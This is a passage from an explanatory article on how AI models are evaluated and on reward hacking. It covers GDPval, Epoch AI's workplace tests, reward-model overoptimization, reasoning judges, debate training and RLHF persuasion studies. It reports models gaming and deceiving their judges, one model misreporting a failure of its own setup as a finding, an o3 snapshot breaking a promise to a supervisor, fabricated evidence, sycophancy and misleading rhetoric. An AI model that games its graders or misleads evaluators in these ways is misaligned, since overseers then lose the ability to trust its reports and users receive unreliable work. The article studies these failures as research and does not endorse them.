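In the original round, GPT-4o beat the professional outright in 12.5 percent of comparisons, o3 in 35.2 percent and GPT-5 in 39.0 percent. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent with ties included, slightly above the 83.0 percent OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. The more expensive Pro versions of these models scored slightly lower, at 82.0 and 82.3 percent, although early testers had found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers more comprehensive and accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro's. These small differences may be chance, because the margin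 of error on each score could be as large as five points if OpenAI again used 220 tasks.

GPT-5.5's score is also a little above 82 percent, the most a model could expect to win from judges who are right 82 percent of the time. The excess may come from ties, or from easier comparisons or biased judges, as explained earlier.

### Layout as one explanation among several

The early results by file type suggest that appearance mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win rate on slides, spreadsheets, PDFs and every other kind of file except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, where no model won often. Judges who gave credit for attractive layout would produce this pattern, because plain text leaves little room for design.

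Other explanations fit the pattern too. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the occupations and tasks that call for plain text tend to differ from those that call for slides or spreadsheets, so the text tasks may have been harder for the models. The human references may also be easier to beat when design counts, because a lawyer or a nurse may write excellent prose but make clumsy slides. Graders may recognize machine-written prose more easily when there is nothing else to look at, which could count against it. Layout can also be part of what the client asked for, as in the golf-club procedure described earlier.

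The judges' written reasons give some evidence that they considered more than appearance. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't deliver or ignored the data they had been given. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors, many of which were plain defects. So the experts penalized missing content, and at least some of the credit for formatting went to documents that worked properly. These written reasons are not conclusive, because a judge who prefers a document for its looks can usually find a more respectable reason to give.

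Layout also has no obvious connection with two other findings. The models' win rates were highest on assignments that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as the assignments got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. The model struggled to work out the missing context. The second finding matters when comparing GDPval with ordinary employment, because judges rated 89 percent of GDPval's tasks as well specified.

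### Work that wins but would be sent back

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and reached a much less favorable result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

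*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation that graded outputs against a rubric of requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, rather than against a rival document. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. If an employee had submitted any of the outputs, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

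Some of the failures were errors of judgment that good formatting could not have fixed. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

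A November update covered newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

GDPval and Epoch AI's tests measure different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent, even though Epoch AI tested newer models. A GDPval judge has to pick the better of two documents or call a tie, even if neither is ready to use, whereas a manager at Epoch AI can reject a document that is better than all the alternatives.

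An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the model meets each one 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. A person doing the same task in a hurry meets each one 55 percent of the time. If the judge prefers whichever document meets more requirements, the model wins or ties about 76 percent of comparisons. It meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. Even a model that met each requirement 95 percent of the time would miss at least one in 40 percent of its attempts.

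The kind of task also affects the result. OpenAI says that GDPval tests "well-specified knowledge work", and Epoch AI describes it in nearly the same words. In Epoch AI's own tasks, the models had to gather context and infer an unwritten house style from examples. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the instructions were shortened, which also suggests that it matters how fully a task is specified, although GPT-5 is a much older model.

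Epoch AI's standard also has limits. Managers send back people's first drafts too, so the models' failure doesn't prove that a new employee would have passed on the first attempt. The selection of tasks also biases the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, it will keep showing failure even while the models take over more of the work. And 11 tasks from one research organization can't represent 44 occupations.

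In GDPval, additional experts also reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3 percent for work that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. A model can therefore produce work that an employer would accept and still lose the comparison. It can also win with unacceptable work if the human reference was worse.

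The difference has practical consequences, because Patwardhan and colleagues use the win rate as an acceptance rate when they estimate how much time a model saves. In their simplest scenario, a professional asks the model for a document, reviews it, and does the whole job alone if the document isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time.

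GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and the professional took 404, so the model was about 90 times as fast. But its work also took 109 minutes to review, and its win rate was 39 percent. If the professional does the task themselves whenever GPT-5's work doesn't win, the average total is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

If an employer would accept only 20 percent of the documents, the same formula gives 437 minutes, which is longer than doing the job without the model. The model saves time only if the employer accepts more than about 28 percent. Epoch AI would have accepted none of the outputs without changes, so by this formula the model would only waste the reviewer's time. But the formula assumes that a rejected document is worthless. If a document that meets 65 percent of the requirements takes less time to repair than to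 replace, the model could still save time even if it never gets the work entirely right.

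## Training against a reward model or an AI judge

A judge that is right about most documents can still be a poor guide for training a model. In an ordinary evaluation, the judge's mistakes don't affect which work it receives. But if a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model produces more and more of the work that the judge overrates, so the judge's accuracy drops even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

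OpenAI researchers saw this happen in an early project on human preferences, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries, and used those summaries as the human reference. They trained a reward model on hired labelers' choices between summaries, then used it to train a language model.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to the human reference summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Length had added about five percentage points to the score of a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, but labelers still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time after Stiennon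 and colleagues controlled for length. The reference summaries may have been weak, since they were a line or two long and written by Reddit users rather than professional editors. But labelers compared both kinds of model with the same references, so that weakness can't explain the difference between them.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, some lightly and some much harder, and had labelers compare each model's summaries with the human reference. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the labelers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

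### How optimization finds a scorer's errors

A reader may care about a summary's accuracy, coverage, tone and much else, but a reward model or AI judge has to turn all of this into one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can then get the same score.

This does little harm early in training. The reward model learned from comparisons between ordinary answers, where the features that raise the score usually go together with quality. For example, a somewhat longer summary often covers more of the post. So the model being trained can raise its score by doing better work.

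As training continues, the model's answers become less like the ones in those comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that has only seen cases in which the longer answer was better. That reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had a similar bias. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the shorter version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

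Training rewards padding as readily as better coverage, so once the model has made the easy improvements, exploiting the scorer's errors may be the easiest way left to raise its score.

Selecting for high scores can make rare errors common, as it did with the cover pages in the earlier example. If a reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to 2 percent of a model's answers, a test on random answers will show only a minor flaw. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers will be one of the mistakes 87 percent of the time. The false approval rate measured before optimization is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterward.

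Random errors alone would be less damaging. Suppose the proxy score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that true quality then rises by only a fraction of any rise in the proxy score, namely

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If answer quality and the reward model's random error have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above the mean is on average one point better than the mean. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Such random error can't explain why the labelers' preference for the summaries fell, so the reward model's errors must have become larger or more one-sided as the summaries became more unusual.

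### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to predict when the decline would begin, which takes far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people. So they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead of human judgments. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked how the gold-standard model scored them.

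They measured the amount of optimization by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take an answer from the optimized model, divide the probability that this model gives the answer by the probability that the starting model would have given it, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimized model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. Since it behaves like a squared distance, the formulas use its square root, *d*:

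best-of-*n* sampling: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The gold score here is the average gain over the starting model. The coefficient *α* (alpha) reflects how quickly optimization improves the answers, and *β* (beta) reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as *d* grows. Researchers estimate both from data, separately for each method.

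The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *α* − 2*βd*, so the peak is at

*d* = *α* / (2*β*),

where the gold score is *α*² / (4*β*). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* − *β* log *d*, so the peak is at

*d* = e<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>,

where the gold score is *β* times *d*. The gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

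For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*. Rank every answer the model might give by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One random answer is equally likely to land at any rank *u*, while the best of *n* answers is *n*·*u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely to land there. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

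For example, if *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 (invented values), the peak is at *d* = 2, a divergence of 4. Choosing the best of about 147 answers produces that divergence.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

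The top-scoring answer out of 60,000 is about as good for the user as the top-scoring answer out of four, although its proxy score is much higher. Choosing from 16 answers already gives 90 percent of the possible gain. Near the peak, the gain changes so little with the number of answers that stopping somewhat too early or too late does little harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They found that larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the gold score declined more slowly. A larger answering model did not overoptimize more, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance.

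Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so one can't compare the two methods by KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages the model from straying, did not give better answers at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

These experiments leave out an important source of error because the gold standard was itself a reward model, which may overrate some of the same answers as its smaller copies. The gold standard also can't show whether labelers' choices match what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton add that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warn that the formulas may no longer hold once models can.

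### What later work changed

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

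Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more preference data helped, but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their model, answers vary in quality with a standard deviation *σ*, the developer has *M* comparisons, and the trained model may move a KL divergence of at most *K* from the start. The average gain in quality then can't exceed

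*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. While *K* is small, the limit grows with √*K*, much like the early, rising part of the older curves. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gains, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

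Extra data therefore raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent. Developers should let the model move further when they have more data, but only in proportion to log *M*.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score it could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. A curve in √(log *M*) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation between proxies trained on different amounts of data, and about 95 to 96 percent when a third of the labels differed from the gold reward model's preference. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log *M* fit about as well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. They have not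 yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a model against a proxy.

### AI judges that reason before they score

Many developers now use a general-purpose AI model as the judge during training. Such a judge can reason about an answer before scoring it, which ought to make it harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this.

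Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold standard. It scored a large set of answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. The smaller judges were versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues then trained three language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

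Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Most eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or giving the judge a detailed list of criteria for each request.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of models trained against the reasoning judges and found that the models had learned to deceive the judges. The models' scores from gpt-oss-120b had also kept rising, which made the reasoning judges appear to solve the problem. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, no longer did what users asked. All 100 of its answers that the researchers inspected contained text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about this pattern, but it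 still gave the answers high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the trained Llama scored 89.6 percent for creative writing. Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent. Another version of Llama, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 percent for creative writing and 86.2 percent on difficult requests, compared with 78.6 and 60.6 percent for GPT-4.1's own answers. These figures are already adjusted for style. The other two language models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

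In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold score fell, which revealed the overoptimization. Here the gold score rose because the model also fooled the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges used in training had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and training against reasoning judges that had not seen those examples led to the usual fall in the gold score. This may be because a judge that closely imitates the gold standard also picks up its weaknesses, so a model that learns to fool one can fool the other. A second AI judge is therefore a poor check on the first, as it was when both judges favored model-written prose.

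Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed any of this. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the models trained against it were the ones gpt-oss-120b marked down.

### Judged accuracy and true accuracy

When problems have known answers, researchers can measure how many of a judge's approvals are false. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models on grade-school math problems, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The judge never saw the answer key. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent during training, but a hidden check showed that only 20 percent were correct, the same as before training.

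The wrong answers also fooled judges from other companies' model families, and a strict panel of three judges accepted 55 percent of them. A judge shown a proposed answer tends to assess how plausible it looks, and different models rate similar answers as plausible. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one lowered its false approval rate from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. When the researchers also used this method during training, false approvals stayed at zero.

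False approvals can inflate scores most on hard tasks. Judged accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a model that is right 95 percent of the time can gain at most five points from false approvals, while one that is right 20 percent of the time can gain up to 80. The remedy of having the judge work out an answer beforehand is also weakest on hard tasks, because the judge must be able to solve the problem. And it is unclear what the judge should work out when a task has no single correct answer, such as writing an operating procedure for a golf club.

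Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always help either. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The judge was GPT-4o, which could compare each response with the correct answer. About 400 steps into training, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a question set it had not trained on, began to climb from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

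Su examined responses to a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of the training run, when judged accuracy was well below its peak. GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the responses correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. Before training, 8 percent had contained it, so training had not improved the model's factual accuracy. Searching for the reference answer can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but this could hardly explain so large a gap.

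The model had gained a presentation style that GPT-4o overrated. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' responses without changing the answers, their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. Grading the same responses five times gave almost identical results, so averaging repeated grades would not have exposed the error.

Only one of Su's 16 training runs went wrong in this way. Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line version and did many more runs, and the problem did not recur. This suggests that the wording of the instructions matters, though Su did not repeat the original run with only the instructions changed. Since the other 15 runs were normal, a few successful runs with a judge don't show that the judge is safe to train against.

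### Models that side with the grader

A model can exploit a judge without any awareness of the judge, as the cover-page example showed, but it can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide that. If the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to carry out the developer's intent.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believed each of them preferred. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed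 to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

The method mostly gave the right answer on models the researchers had trained to please the grader, the user or the developer's leadership. The exception was the model trained to please the user, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think its training had not fully overcome an existing preference for the grader.

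They then examined four snapshots from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other, the results changed much less between snapshots. So the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

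The same shift appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

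Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more often. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a cheating version trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention the cheating methods, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than those methods.

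The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main tests, the increase was small or uncertain. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways, although that would not easily explain why the shift grew over the run. If the result holds more widely, fixing a judge's known biases one at a time will do only limited good, because a model that tries to please its grader can look for whatever the next judge seems to reward. Such a model may also behave honestly on a test only because it believes the test rewards honesty.

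### Better reward models and fresh judgments

Several methods reduce overoptimization, but none eliminates it. Larger reward models help, as does training them on more comparisons. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for using several reward models together. This should work best when the models make different mistakes, but the panel that accepted 55 percent of wrong math answers shows that AI judges often make the same ones. Developers can also stop training early or cap the reward so that very high scores bring no further benefit.

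Another remedy is to collect new judgments as the model changes. People compare the model's latest answers, including those that exploit the current reward model, and a new reward model learns from their choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit by assuming that a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, and that *α* and *β* stay the same. Each round covers *d*/*k*, and adding up the rounds gives

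gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*).

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is *βd*. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds *βd* × log 4, making the total gain about 2.4 times as large. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the formula must fail at some point because it predicts unlimited gains from ever more rounds. The calculation also assumes that people recognize the exploitative answers as bad, but preference training can make wrong answers more convincing to people too.

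### Adding a debate opponent

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a way to help the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model being trained acted as both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

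Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Late in training, nearly every solution contained material meant to manipulate the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate with a critic recovered about 45 percent of the difference, calculated as (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

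Peak accuracy improves by only about two points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. On math problems, researchers can use the answer key to pick the version of the model from just before the decline. Without an answer key, they wouldn't know when the decline had begun, so they need a training method they can safely leave running.

Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, but letting the generator reply to the critic restored much of the lost accuracy. The extra reply made no difference with the normal judge.

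The critic pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but it often behaved badly. It quibbled over the wording of problems and, with the weakened judge, invented errors. The researchers had instructed one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training against the generator overrode this instruction. In an accompanying post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's bad behavior is acceptable in principle, because only the generator's first answer goes to users after training, and the critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as possible.

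But a critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew longer, the judge sided with it on almost every problem, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words worked, but it may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe that when current models are trained with debate, the debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

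The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, the usual format of a judged evaluation, than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This happened because the judge chose between solutions partly on grounds other than correctness.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless training includes something to counter it. Debate countered it on math problems but made training slower and more complicated. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on tasks without a definite answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

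## Persuasion and flattery of human judges

Human judges can make errors that favor a model. The model may argue for a wrong answer so convincingly that the judge believes it, or it may agree with the judge and praise them, so that a poor answer seems good.

### Making wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval improves a model's work or only its ability to convince people. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier, using tasks with known answers so they could count how often people approved incorrect answers.

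One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages several thousand words long. The model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and decide which answer was right. Most of the 35 evaluators were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The other task used APPS, a programming benchmark. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

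For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained separate models against two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

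| Source of the reward | False approval rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first experiment, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

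The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The change was in the model's outputs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

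The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Those tests could make a worse program look better. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's.

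When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers convincing.

### A dispute about the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the code. In the reading task, the reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which, according to GPT-4o, was too short to settle the question in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, the training could teach little except how to sound right.

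Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model that could read long texts. They showed both models the whole passage and had the trained model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and instructions with the passages again missing or cut short. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little about the task, but it can't fully explain the exploitation. The choice of model or the instructions must also have mattered, but the researchers did not test these separately.

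Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article. They also said that many training systems cut off long inputs, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, because a developer would normally give both models the text they need. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and faults in the training code don't change how people responded to the outputs. Evaluators approved more wrong answers even when they had the full passage. The experiment therefore shows that when the reward can't separate true answers from false ones, a model can learn to give plausible answers that also convince people who could have checked them.

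The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment, but they doubt that these faults account for most of the effect. The reward's reliance on two easy tests is also a realistic flaw, since human evaluators wrote similar tests.

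### Confident tone

A confident tone can be enough to make people believe a model, even when it invents no evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowd workers looked for errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

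The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the text sounded authoritative and fewer when it sounded cautious. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought they contained more. A model that admitted uncertainty would therefore have scored lower for accuracy despite making fewer errors.

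Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison between crowd workers and researchers is stronger evidence of bias because it measures errors that the crowd workers missed. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, so they were not a fully independent standard.

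Asking judges to rate accuracy separately from quality helps less than one might expect. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers answers that belonged to a different request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, even though their facts were as true as before. Presumably, a bad first impression lowered their other ratings, and a good one could raise them.

Some evidence suggests that training increases these tendencies. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere models trained on preference scores by a different method. The models also differed in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the same model before and after RLHF. The share of its responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 percent.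 On the Marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading statements that were technically true.

### How persuasive current models are

Models from 2025 and 2026 can persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

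In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's main advantage was apparently how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the different groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

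People could hardly tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also contributed about as much as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A judge who rated these conversations by how informative they felt would therefore have rewarded false claims almost as much as true ones.

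Persuasive models can still be accurate. Some of the AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that accuracy fell disproportionately in the most persuasive models it tested.

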